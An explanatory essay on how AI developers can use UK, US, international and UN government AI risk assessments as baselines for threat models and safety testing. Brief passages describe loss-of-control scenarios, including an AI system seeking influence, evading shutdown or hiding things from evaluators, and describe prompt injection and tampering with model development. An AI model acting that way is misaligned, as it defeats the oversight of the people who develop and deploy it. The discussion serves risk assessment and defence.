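# Government AI risk assessments as reference baselines for AI developers

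## What these documents are and what a baseline is for

A government AI risk assessment is a document that a government or an intergovernmental body writes or commissions to describe what AI systems can do and what harm could follow. The UK government published its first on the most capable systems in October 2023, shortly before it hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Two US federal bodies, a group of scientists with a mandate from thirty countries and a United Nations panel have since produced others. Most of the writers were addressing ministers and officials, but AI developers can also use these documents as reference baselines. A reference baseline is an outside document that a developer takes as its starting point, and the developer must explain any departure from it.

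A company that uses a government paper as a baseline takes on a duty to explain its departures from it, whereas mentioning the paper in a footnote commits the company to nothing. When the company works through the paper's list of threats and states which ones it set aside and why, outsiders have something to check.

### Terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide variety of tasks. The UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023) gives OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic as examples. It defines frontier models as those that match or exceed "today's most advanced models", so which models qualify changes as the technology does.

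Many frontier developers publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when a model has them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A framework usually sets capability thresholds, levels of dangerous capability at which it requires stronger safeguards. Bengio and colleagues also report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Outsiders learn of such results mainly from the system card (some developers call it a model card), which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards.

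The thresholds and tests are based on a threat model, which describes who or what could cause harm with an AI system, by what steps, and how severe the harm would be. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses a narrower unit called a threat profile. In NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a profile consists of a malicious task, the actor who might attempt it, how that actor would use the model, and how harm would follow. One capability can require several profiles. For example, a criminal gang and a state could both use software that finds security flaws automatically, but for different ends. Every profile includes a malicious actor, and NIST left accidental harms out of scope, so a developer that builds its whole threat model from these profiles will omit damage that nobody intended.

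Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. Uplift studies provide part of the evidence for it by comparing how well people do a task with and without an AI model. The result depends on what the model is compared with. Suppose 10 in 100 untrained people complete a laboratory task with a search engine, 25 with last year's AI models, and 30 with a new one. The new model adds 20 percentage points over the search engine but 5 over last year's models. NIST recommends counting existing models among the alternatives, which gives the smaller figure. That is reasonable if the question is what one release changes, but the total risk can climb over a series of releases that each add little. Anyone who reads "low marginal risk" in a system card therefore needs to know what the developer compared the model with.

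Uplift also differs from risk. NIST defines risk as a combination of the probability of a harm and its magnitude, and an experiment on a laboratory task measures neither directly. Assessing risk requires separate estimates of whether anyone would try to cause harm, whether they could get the materials, and how many people they could hurt.

### The main documents

The UK paper came first. Officials wrote it to inform the Bletchley summit and concluded that AI risk needed more research.

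In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 led to two documents. The Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) prepared one of them, a report to the president on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, dates the report to 29 April 2024. It became public only in June, on the 21st according to the trade publication MeriTalk, or on the 24th according to Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024). The April date is safer to cite because the report could not include evidence from after it.

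The same order directed the Secretary of Commerce to establish guidelines for developers. In response, the US AI Safety Institute, a body within NIST, issued two drafts of NIST AI 800-1. The first, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), has 22 numbered pages, and the second, from January 2025, has 64. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the additions include appendices on chemical and biological misuse, cyber misuse and ways of measuring risk. A developer that claims to follow "NIST AI 800-1" should therefore say which draft it means.

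The *International AI Safety Report* began at Bletchley, where, by the UK government's account, thirty nations agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier AI risks. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. A "Key Update" followed in October 2025, according to the encyclopedia entry *International AI Safety Report*, and a second edition in February 2026. The newest document in the group is the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the first product of a panel that the General Assembly established in 2025. It is 59 pages long, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*.

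| Document and date | Author | Who asked for it | Length | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI*, October 2023 | UK government | The UK government itself, for the AI Safety Summit | 45 pages | Discussion paper |
| DHS report on AI and CBRN threats, completed April 2024, public June 2024 | Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, DHS | The US president, through Executive Order 14110 | 24 pages | Report to the president, with recommendations |
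| NIST AI 800-1, drafts of July 2024 and January 2025 | US AI Safety Institute at NIST | The US president, through Executive Order 14110 and, for the second draft, also a national security memorandum of October 2024 | 22 and 64 numbered pages | Draft voluntary guidelines for developers |
| *International AI Safety Report*, January 2025 and February 2026, with a Key Update in October 2025 | Independent experts under Yoshua Bengio as chair | The countries at the Bletchley summit | 2026 edition: 156 pages before the references | Synthesis of existing research |
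| UN panel's preliminary report, July 2026 | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 40 members | The UN General Assembly, through resolution 79/325 | 59 pages | Preliminary scientific assessment |

Only NIST wrote mainly for developers. The UN panel's co-chairs called their report a "common baseline", according to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. They meant a body of evidence for governments to draw on. A developer that uses the UN report or the *International AI Safety Report* has to turn a text written for policymakers into something its engineers can test.

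The documents are also not fully independent of one another, because some of the same people worked on them. Bengio sat on the expert panel that reviewed the UK paper in 2023, chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel. Two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. This overlap doesn't make the findings wrong, but a claim that appears in three of these documents may be weaker evidence than three separate confirmations.

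### Three uses

The simplest way for a developer to use an official assessment is as a set of scenarios to test for. The UK paper, for instance, treats loss of control over AI systems as a separate risk from the misuse of AI for dangerous science, cyberattacks and disinformation. A developer that adopts the paper as its baseline but tests only for weapons and hacking should explain to its readers why it left out loss of control. Even a scenario named only in a heading is useful in this way, because readers can point out that a developer hasn't tested for it.

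An official text can also supply definitions or thresholds. Executive Order 14110 counts a model as "dual-use" if, among other possibilities, it could do serious harm by "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, synthesise, acquire or use CBRN weapons. A developer that copied those words into its safety framework as a capability threshold would have specified the kind of person (a non-expert) and the range of activities, but not what "substantially" means. The order gives no number, so two companies with identical wording could still apply different thresholds.

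NIST AI 800-1 is an example of a prescribed method, although it is voluntary and NIST allows alternatives. Before training a model, the developer forecasts its capabilities from similar models already in use and lists threat profiles. For each profile, the developer then estimates the likelihood and size of the harm, taking into account the tools the attacker already has. Later, it tests the model on tasks tied to each profile and chooses safeguards in proportion to the risk. It keeps records at every stage, including how it judged the list of profiles to be complete enough.

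The method does not specify how much risk is too much. In the July 2024 draft, NIST recommended that each organisation define its own threshold of unacceptable risk for every profile. In the corresponding passage of the January 2025 draft, NIST instead has the developer match expected capabilities to safeguards and consider the risk in light of its own "organizational risk tolerances". Under either draft, two companies could follow the guidance, find the same level of risk and make opposite decisions about release.

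NIST offers a usable model for explaining departures from a baseline. A developer that replaces one of NIST's recommended practices with its own can document the substitute to a similar standard and explain why it works at least as well. Developers could apply the same rule to scenarios and definitions borrowed from the other documents. If a company says only that it "drew on" a government assessment, readers can't tell whether it used a list of threats, some wording or a procedure, and these commit the company to very different things.

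### Why anyone wants an outside baseline

An outside document is useful partly because a developer writing its threat model alone may leave threats out. The threat model determines the tests, and the tests determine what appears in the system card. If the company never listed a threat, it won't test for it, and a reader of the card cannot tell whether the company examined and dismissed the threat or never considered it. Companies have reasons to keep the list short, since tests cost money and a bad result can delay a product or oblige the company to add safeguards. In 2023, UK officials listed developers' insufficient incentives to invest in reducing risk among the factors that aggravate every other danger. The United Nations panel, explaining in 2026 why independent assessment had become urgent, observed that leading developers had begun to restrict models that exceed "internally defined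 risk thresholds". In those cases, the company that wants to sell the model also sets the threshold and decides whether the model exceeds it.

NIST notes that general-purpose models are used in fields their makers never considered. Even an honest team can miss a threat because nobody on it has worked in the relevant field.

The other main reason for a baseline is to compare companies. Suppose one developer assumes an attacker with no training in biology and nothing but a chat window, while another assumes a graduate biologist who connects the model to laboratory software. Both report no significant uplift. The second result is far more reassuring, but a reader who sees only the two conclusions will treat them as equal. The DHS office found a similar problem. It reported in 2024 that developers had set up their own evaluations and adversarial testing. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary,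 their varied approaches, together with the dual-use nature of the science, led to inconsistencies. A common description of the attacker would remove one source of the differences, but results would still depend on how hard the testers work to draw out what the model can do.

Governments may also know more than developers. NIST notes that information on chemical and biological weapons is often closely guarded and that developers may lack the expertise to assess such risks. The UK government's press release *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* lists intelligence assessments, which companies cannot consult at will, among the sources for the government's 2023 paper.

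Using these documents as baselines has drawbacks. According to NIST, a model's first developer has the most insight into its design and baseline capabilities, so an outside author will know less about the system. Companies may also test only for the risks on an official list, even though the UK officials warned that they had omitted many. Nor are these documents entirely independent of AI developers. Private AI laboratories contributed to the DHS report, according to CDO Magazine's *DHS Report Highlights AI’s Ability to Amplify Biochemical and Nuclear Threats* (2024). Under the July 2024 draft of NIST AI 800-1, the documentation that a developer could share with the public or selected parties includes a list of key threat profiles, and the note on that item refers to the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Magic. A developer that adopts such a document may therefore be adopting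 some of its own ideas under a government's name.

These objections count against treating an official assessment as a complete threat model, but much less against using it as a minimum list. A developer may add to that list freely but must state a reason for removing anything from it.

### Questions to put to any such document

How much weight even a minimum can bear depends on the particular document. Anyone who means to rely on one, or to judge a developer that has, needs answers to the following:

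1. Which threats does it cover, and does it give actors, steps and harms or only name the danger?
2. Does it state a government's position, or only the views of the people who wrote it?
3. Is it still current policy, or has a later government withdrawn or replaced it?
4. What did officials leave out of the public version for reasons of secrecy?
5. How old is the evidence, and which AI models had the writers seen?
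6. Can a developer turn its passages into a threat model specific enough to test, and what must come from elsewhere?
7. Does any law oblige the developer to take it into account?
8. Does the developer's own framework or system card cite it, and for a scenario, a definition or a method?

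## What the UK and US threat assessments contain

A developer can test a model against an official assessment only if the assessment describes an attack or an accident in enough detail to imitate. That detail has six components: the actor, the actor's starting skill, the steps that lead to harm, the step at which AI helps, the severity of the harm, and its likelihood. Starting skill is separate because a chatbot answer that helps a novice a great deal can be useless to a specialist. The UK's 2023 paper, the DHS report and a series of British cyber threat assessments differ widely in how many of the six they contain.

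### The UK's 2023 paper and its annexes

*Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, groups risks under misuse, loss of control and societal harms, the last of which covers a degraded information environment, disruption to jobs, and bias. It calls these risks "salient examples" and does not rank them, although it describes a loss of trust in AI as the "overarching risk".

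The officials were fairly specific about where AI could help with biological and chemical weapons. Models in 2023 could tailor scientific knowledge to the user and had some ability to design and troubleshoot experiments. They could also send instructions to laboratory robots or to cloud labs, which run experiments for remote customers. Significant barriers remained for novel laboratory work, though the officials thought that better AI and more automation could lower some of them. They also acknowledged that it was unclear whether frontier models added anything to a web search, because studies did not yet control for this. The passage gives threat modellers a list of ways AI might help, but no estimate of marginal risk.

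The officials distinguished between AI that teaches unskilled cyberattackers and AI that saves skilled ones time. These need different tests, one of whether a novice succeeds at all and one of how quickly an expert finishes. The officials judged that AI was of limited help to novices in 2023 because models often gave wrong or useless answers.

The officials gave no probability for loss of control, but they described two routes to it, which can reinforce each other. In the first, people hand more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems are cheaper or perform better, until taking the decisions back becomes expensive or risky. In the second, an AI system acts to increase its own influence. It would need both the capability to succeed against countermeasures and a disposition to seek influence, which could come from a malicious person's instructions or from goals that its developers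 did not intend.

The UK government named three capabilities of this kind: manipulating people, attacking computer systems, and surviving, copying itself and adapting online. The evidence on manipulation included an online study in which 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from an opinionated language model, then agreed with the model's opinion considerably more often in a later survey. No AI system could replicate and adapt on its own in 2023, though AI agents could perform some of the relevant tasks. A catastrophe would also require the system to have some control over, for example, military or financial systems. The government called this "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". A developer can still test for each capability separately without first deciding how likely such a catastrophe is.

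The UK Government Office for Science consulted more than 50 experts for *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023). The report lists eight categories of future risk, and only one is about giving new capabilities to a malicious actor. The others include misapplication by people who mean no harm, poor performance, unintended interactions between AI systems, and overreliance that society cannot undo.

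The annex also describes three pathways to catastrophic or existential harm. A system might pursue its goal against human interests and avoid being switched off, one company's model might come to control several key systems and then fail, or people might become irreversibly dependent on systems they don't fully understand. The experts broadly agreed on which characteristics would make these outcomes more likely, including autonomy, self-improvement and the ability to evade shutdown, but had no agreed way to measure them. The office wrote that the evidence was insufficient to rule out an existential threat and that many experts thought one very unlikely, so a developer could accurately quote either finding alone.

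Annex A also summarises five scenarios for 2030, and the UK government lists a separate scenarios report as Annex C. The scenarios vary in how capable AI becomes, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate:

- Open-source developers release highly autonomous agents, and some users cause serious harm with them.
- Narrower systems automate enough work to provoke a public backlash.
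- Many moderately capable systems spread, and fraud and other misuse overwhelm the authorities.
- A company launches a service that it calls artificial general intelligence, and evaluators cannot tell whether the system is hiding something from them.
- AI disappoints its investors and users.

The office deliberately left out new government interventions and any largely favourable future because it wanted policymakers to test their plans against difficult conditions. The five scenarios are therefore more useful for stress-testing safeguards than for forecasting, and they should not be treated as equally likely. For example, suspending abusive accounts would do little in the open-source scenario, where attackers can run the model themselves.

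The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* is closest in form to an intelligence assessment, and officials based it partly on intelligence. They looked about 18 months ahead and excluded military uses. They judged that criminals were highly likely to adopt generative AI at the same pace as the general population, with a few innovative groups adopting it sooner. Terrorists could use it for propaganda, recruitment, funding, weapons development and attack planning.

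Annex B names six risks: cyberattacks, new vulnerabilities in systems that incorporate AI, erosion of trust in information, political influence, insecure use, and instruction on weapons. Unlike the discussion paper, it also ranks the broad areas of danger. Officials expected digital risks to be the most likely and to have the highest impact to 2025, and political and societal risks to become as significant. Annex B grades likelihood more carefully than the other annexes, but it does not include loss of control among the six risks or grade its likelihood.

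The officials judged that dependence on physical supply chains would "almost certainly" remain an impediment to using generative AI for sophisticated physical attacks. Components, manufacturing equipment and tacit knowledge (know-how that people acquire by doing) would also remain barriers, although these barriers had been falling and AI could lower them faster. The officials were rating how likely supply-chain dependence was to remain an obstacle. Some attackers could still get past it, so a developer cannot infer a low probability of attack from the rating.

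### The DHS report on chemical and biological threats

The American report covers only CBRN threats. Its central finding, as quoted by Bloomberg Government, is that wide access to AI may give malign actors an "enhanced ability to conceptualize and conduct CBRN attacks". Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the DHS office responsible for the report, said in GZERO Media's *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat* that AI would lower barriers "for all actors, including malign actors", and that the report was an attempt to limit the dangers without losing the benefits for chemistry and biology.

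According to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Releases Report on Impact of AI on CBRN Threats*, the office considered AI in combination with limitations in US biological and chemical security regulations and their enforcement. An AI company can make its model refuse a request but cannot inspect a laboratory or its suppliers, so its estimate of the risk depends partly on controls that other people run.

Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) reported that access to laboratory facilities was still a hurdle for attackers, but that cloud labs could let someone develop weapons components in secret. The UK officials had discussed cloud labs as places where a language model could direct experiments. Concealment is a different concern, and a test limited to chat questions and answers would miss it. A developer that lets its model operate external services would need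 to ask whether the model could also help a customer hide the purpose of an order.

Most of the recommendations are for government. According to MeriTalk, they include regularly sharing threat information among federal agencies and with state, local, tribal and territorial authorities, and a federal programme to educate policymakers, scientists and the public. The office also wanted AI included in all phases of planning against terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, according to CDO Magazine, and wanted agencies and commercial suppliers to use AI responsibly in designing protective equipment and vaccines.

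Two other proposals are more useful to developers: adopting guardrails against reverse engineering, loss or leakage, and using a DHS advisory board on AI safety and security to establish best practices. FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* linked the package to earlier voluntary commitments. Whatever their status since the change of administration in 2025, these proposals describe protective measures, and a developer would still have to work out which attacks the measures should stop.

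### The NCSC's assessments of AI and cyberattacks

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the UK government's technical authority on cyber security. It has repeatedly assessed the effect of AI on attackers since early 2024, and each assessment covers about two years.

The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, from January 2024, comes closest of these documents to offering a ready-made threat model. It divides attackers into three groups by skill and resources. The top group consists of highly capable states. The middle group consists of other capable states, companies that sell to states, and organised crime. The bottom group consists of less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, and hacktivists, who attack for a political cause.

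The analysts then graded how much AI would help each group at five stages of an attack: researching the target, tricking people or obtaining their passwords, building malicious software, moving through the network after breaking in ("lateral movement"), and taking data out. The least-skilled group would gain most in tricking people and obtaining passwords, graded "significant uplift", and would gain nothing in lateral movement. For building malicious software, the analysts gave highly capable states a "realistic possibility of uplift" and the middle group "minimal uplift".

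From lowest to highest, the grades are minimal uplift, moderate uplift, uplift and significant uplift, so "uplift" on its own ranks above "moderate uplift". The grades are not defined numerically, and a "significant" gain from a low base could still leave a novice far behind a professional. The assessment assumes that no breakthrough in transformative AI would occur during the period, and the analysts wanted readers to keep that assumption under review.

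The NCSC expresses likelihood in the fixed vocabulary of British intelligence analysts. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the probability range for each term. Annex B of the 2023 paper uses the same scale, with the end points rounded to 0 and 100 per cent.

| Term | Probability | Example of a judgement | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% | Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 | NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, May 2025 |
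| Highly unlikely | About 10–20% | Open-source models overtake the leading commercial ones by 2025 | UK government, Annex B |
| Unlikely | About 25–35% | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyberattacks emerge by 2027 | NCSC, May 2025 |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% | Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defences lag or stay the same | NCSC, May 2025 |
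| Likely or probable | About 55–75% | Criminals' use of AI to gain access adds to the global ransomware threat in the near term | NCSC, January 2024 |
| Highly likely | About 80–90% | AI tools give a wider range of attackers the ability to intrude | NCSC, May 2025 |
| Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% | AI makes parts of intrusion operations more effective and efficient | NCSC, May 2025 |

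Analysts express probability in words because most of their judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55 per cent would look too precise. However, outsiders may read the words in their everyday sense. A developer might see fully automated attacks described as "unlikely" and drop the scenario, even though the analysts gave it roughly a one-in-three or one-in-four chance, which is a strong reason to test when the harm would be severe.

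A high probability rating can also mislead. The judgement that AI will "almost certainly" make "elements" of intrusion more effective would be true even if the improvement were very small, so it gives testers little to aim for. The judgement about critical systems is more useful, but it holds only if defences fail to improve, and anyone who uses its probability in a threat model needs to include that condition.

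British analysts also rate their confidence as high, moderate or low on a separate scale. The rating reflects how good the information is, how rigorously the analysts examined it and how complex or changeable the subject is. Two judgements can both be "likely" even if one is based on solid reporting and the other on fragments. The NCSC printed no confidence ratings in its January 2024 and May 2025 papers, so a developer cannot tell which judgements new evidence would most easily overturn.

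In its May 2025 paper, the NCSC shifted its focus from deception to software flaws. It judged that the most significant development was highly likely to come from AI that helps attackers find vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. The time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation had already shrunk to days, and AI would almost certainly shorten it further. Advanced attacks would still need skilled people to be involved.

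The analysts also covered attacks on AI systems themselves, a subject that the January 2024 paper leaves out. For example, an attacker can hide instructions in material that an AI system reads, then use that system to reach others connected to it. The NCSC warned that developers rushing to release a leading model might put speed ahead of security. A threat model that considers only users asking for forbidden help would miss attacks made through the developer's own product.

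A newer NCSC assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), has projections to 2028. It appeared alongside the centre's annual review of 3 November 2026, according to *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary by the technology trade association techUK. techUK reports that the NCSC expects states to be able to use AI in their cyber operations by 2028, and thinks attackers will likely use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical UK infrastructure by then. Constantin (2026) also uses "likely" in the headline of *NCSC annual review*. The word means 55 to 75 per cent on the official scale, but developers should check the wording in the original assessment before using that number, since journalists and trade bodies may use "likely" in its ordinary sense.

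Attackers' goals seem to be the most stable part of the threat. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC calls AI "unlikely to fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors" but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. A developer updating an older baseline could therefore keep its list of actors longer than its estimates of what AI can do for them, particularly as the NCSC has also published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

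### The six components compared

The table marks each component as present, vague or missing. The NCSC column covers the January 2024 and May 2025 papers. The DHS column is based on the wording that news coverage and Callahan made public, so its marks are provisional.

| Component | UK 2023 paper and annexes | DHS report, 2024 | NCSC, 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Present for misuse: "political activists and lone actors" | Vague: "malign actors" | Present: "opportunistic cyber criminals" |
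| Starting skill | Vague: "less sophisticated threat actors" | Vague: "all actors" | Present: "Novice cyber skills, limited resource" |
| Steps to harm | Vague for weapons, where the annex lists barriers such as "tacit knowledge" but no sequence | Vague: "conceptualize and conduct" | Present from "reconnaissance" to "exfiltration" |
| Step where AI helps | Present, without a size: "design and troubleshoot laboratory experiments" | Vague: "enhanced ability" | Present, with a grade: "Significant uplift (from low base)" |
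| Severity | Vague: "The aggregate risk is significant" | Not scored, as the coverage does not settle it | Vague: "more impactful" |
| Likelihood | Present for several misuse risks ("highly likely"), missing for loss of control ("hotly disputed") | Vague: "may create novel risks" | Present: "unlikely to 2027" |

The NCSC does best partly because cyberattacks are easier to assess. They happen constantly, and defenders can observe their stages. Attacks with biological weapons are rare, and governments have good reasons not to publish the steps, so a mark of "vague" in the weapons rows doesn't necessarily mean the work was careless.

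The British documents are weakest on severity. Officials wrote of "significant" risk and "more impactful" attacks without tying either phrase to a number of victims or a sum of money. A developer whose safety framework sets capability thresholds by the scale of harm will have to find that scale elsewhere.

### Whether the documents are too general to use

An engineer could reasonably object that nobody can test a model against papers like these. Annex B, for example, forecasts that generative AI will lower barriers for "less sophisticated threat actors". To turn that forecast into an uplift study, the engineer has to decide what training the participants have, which task they attempt, how long they get, what tools the comparison group may use, and how large an improvement counts as a lower barrier. The officials themselves asked readers to treat the discussion paper as "the start of a conversation".

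The usual defence is that officials wrote for ministers, who need priorities rather than test protocols, and the documents support this. The Government Office for Science designed its scenarios to help policymakers, industry and civil society try out possible actions, and the NCSC says its judgements inform policy decisions. A minister dividing a budget between cyber defence and biosecurity needs to know which danger is more likely, which would do more damage and how soon each might arrive, and the pass mark for a laboratory exercise would not help with that.

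An assessment's priorities can also constrain a developer. Annex B ranks digital risks first for the period to 2025, so a company that adopted it as a baseline but tested mainly for biological weapons would be departing from it. The company might have a good reason to give, for instance that a biological attack is less likely but could kill far more people.

This defence is weaker for the discussion paper, which groups risks under headings but does not rank them. It also applies only to the officials. A developer that cites a general passage without adding a skill level, task or comparison of its own has not solved the engineer's problem, and should not present the citation as a threat model.

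The objection is also weaker against some documents than others. In January 2024 the NCSC expected AI to give novices no help with lateral movement over the following two years. A developer could test whether novices using a new model move further through a practice network than novices without the model. If they do, the model exceeds the baseline, and the developer has a specific difference to explain.

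## What the International AI Safety Report offers as a shared reference

The NCSC grades how much AI helps an attacker, and a developer's tests can confirm or contradict that grade. The *International AI Safety Report* instead surveys the research on general-purpose AI. About thirty people write it, government nominees and companies comment on the drafts, and nobody involved is responsible for telling developers what to do. The report therefore has a broader base than any national assessment, but developers may find it harder to use as a baseline.

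### Who writes the report and who only comments

As host of the Bletchley summit, the UK commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair the report. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first edition, which give the chair the final decision on the report's scope, writers and wording. The rules require the writers to state where experts agree, explain where and why they disagree, and stay neutral on policy. According to the UK government, bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change inspired these principles.

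For the 2026 edition, Bengio led a team of more than 30 writers from universities, research institutes and think tanks. Bengio and colleagues say the team had "full discretion" over the content. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to an Expert Advisory Panel of government nominees, to 24 senior advisers such as the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and to reviewers from civil society and industry. Bengio and the writers decided which comments to accept.

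The panel has members from 29 countries, including China, India and the UK, and from the EU, the OECD and the UN. The United States is not listed. Panel members gave only technical feedback. Under the 2024 rules, the chair seeks consensus among them and decides if there is none. Members who still disagree may record their views in a footnote or an appendix.

Members of the International AI Safety Report's panel can object to a sentence but cannot vote to remove it. This protects findings that a government dislikes, but it also means that no government has agreed to the text. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested a more powerful advisory council for the UN's scientific panel. To encourage political buy-in, the council could amend the annual report by a two-thirds majority and would approve the final text.

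The industry reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They could correct mistakes about their own systems and argue for gentler wording. Having read the draft, they would find it hard to dismiss the report later as uninformed.

Staff at UK AISI and Mila run the secretariat. The UK government has agreed with the participating countries to keep providing the secretariat until they choose a long-term international host. The UK owns the copyright, but most of the text is under an open licence, so a developer may copy a definition or a list of threats into its own documents.

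Descriptions of the report often exaggerate how many people wrote it. Bengio and colleagues refer in one place to over 100 experts who guided its development, and in another to a "writing team" of over 100 that includes the advisory panel. Liu and Yuan (2026), two researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, write in *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* that more than 100 experts from over 30 countries and international organisations compiled it. A developer that cites the report as the agreed view of thirty governments wrongly treats their comments on a draft as an endorsement.

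### What the 2026 edition covers

The second edition came out on 3 February 2026 and uses evidence published before December 2025. It has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview with the chair.

The report has three parts. The opening part describes what general-purpose AI can do and how that might change by 2030. It includes forecasts that the team developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, and four scenarios from the OECD that range from stagnation to much faster progress. The closing part describes how developers and governments manage risk, including through threat modelling, safeguards and incident reporting. Between them is the part most relevant to a threat model, with eight sections in three groups:

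- **Malicious use:** AI-generated content and crime, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks.
- **Malfunctions:** unreliable systems and loss of control.
- **Systemic risks:** effects on the labour market and on human autonomy.

The word "systemic" means different things in the International AI Safety Report and the EU AI Act, which matters to anyone copying these headings into a legal document. The report uses it for harms that result from widespread use of AI, such as job losses. The Act uses it for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models, which could include misuse that the report puts under a different heading.

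The 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition is limited to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio writes in his foreword that rigorous analysis is especially valuable for these risks because so much about them is uncertain, and that a narrower report would complement other work, including that of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel's *Preliminary Report* has a wider scope, covering seven domains that include human rights, child safety and the environment. The panel's next annual report will inform a UN meeting in May 2027.

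The 2026 International AI Safety Report has no section on bias or privacy. Its writers dropped these subjects for reasons other than the dangers having passed. A developer that uses only this edition should therefore name the edition it used and say where it deals with these risks.

Each risk section opens with a box of key information, followed by the evidence and then short passages headed "Updates", "Evidence gaps", "Mitigations" and "Challenges for policymakers". A developer can use the updates to see which parts of an older threat model to revisit, and the evidence gaps to see where its own tests could add evidence. The passage on mitigations describes the weaknesses of common safeguards as well as their uses.

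### What a threat modeller can take from the cyberattack section

The section on cyberattacks includes a diagram of the stages of an attack, from reconnaissance through exploiting a software flaw to the final objective, such as stealing data or destroying systems. AI helped more with some stages than others. The evidence was particularly strong that it helps find vulnerabilities, and models could also write malicious code and disguise it. They were much worse at long operations, in which they issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors.

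A developer can turn each of those failures into a test. If a new model no longer makes such mistakes, it has overcome one of the limits that Bengio and colleagues observed, and the developer needs to explain why its results differ from the report's.

The section's results can also help a developer choose a test. One AI system placed in the top 3% at picoCTF 2025, a high-school-level hacking contest, but solved no challenges in PlaidCTF, a professional-level contest. A system card that reports only high-school-level contests would give little evidence of how much a system could help skilled attackers. In November 2025, one AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people stepping in at critical decision points. Bengio and colleagues knew of no real attack that AI had carried out from start to finish without people. That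 finding may be out of date, so a developer should check newer incident reports before repeating it.

Quoting the summary boxes without reading the text behind them is also risky. According to the key information on cyberattacks, an AI agent identified 77% of vulnerabilities "in real software". The software was real, but the organisers of the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge, the contest that produced this result, had put those vulnerabilities into it, as described in the body of the section. The agent also found some unintentional flaws, but the 77% does not measure how many of those it would catch. A developer that copies the summary would start from a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

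The International AI Safety Report's most useful material on likelihood is a table on how far AI contributed to trends in four kinds of threat between 2024 and 2025. The report rates AI as "very likely" to have contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes, and "likely" to have contributed to the sustained level of influence operations. AI's contribution to the theft of data and passwords appeared limited, and it seemed to have played a part in the development of attacks, though probably a secondary one. The table includes phishing only for comparison, because it is outside the scope of that section of the report. The judgments are least certain for the technical attacks that the section mainly covers.

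Much of the evidence behind these judgements comes from companies' own threat reports. The judgements concern the causes of past trends and are not forecasts. The NCSC, by contrast, forecasts that fully automated advanced attacks are "unlikely" by 2027, which gives a developer a probability range and a date.

The next table applies the six components from the previous section to the chapter on cyberattacks.

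| Component | What Bengio and colleagues provide | What the developer still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Criminal groups and state-associated attackers, both already using AI | Which of them to plan for |
| Starting skill | Evidence that ready-made AI tools lower the skill an attacker needs | What training test participants should have |
| Steps to harm | A chain of stages from reconnaissance to the attacker's objective | Which stages to test, and on what kind of network |
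| Step where AI helps | Strong evidence for finding flaws, weaker for long operations | How large a gain counts as dangerous |
| Severity | Types of harm, such as data breaches and attacks on critical infrastructure | A scale, for instance in victims or money |
| Likelihood | Judgements about AI's part in past trends | The chance of an attack while the model is in use |

Like the NCSC's May 2025 paper, the section also covers attacks on AI systems themselves. One example is tampering, in which someone interferes with a model's development so that it later behaves in ways its users don't expect.

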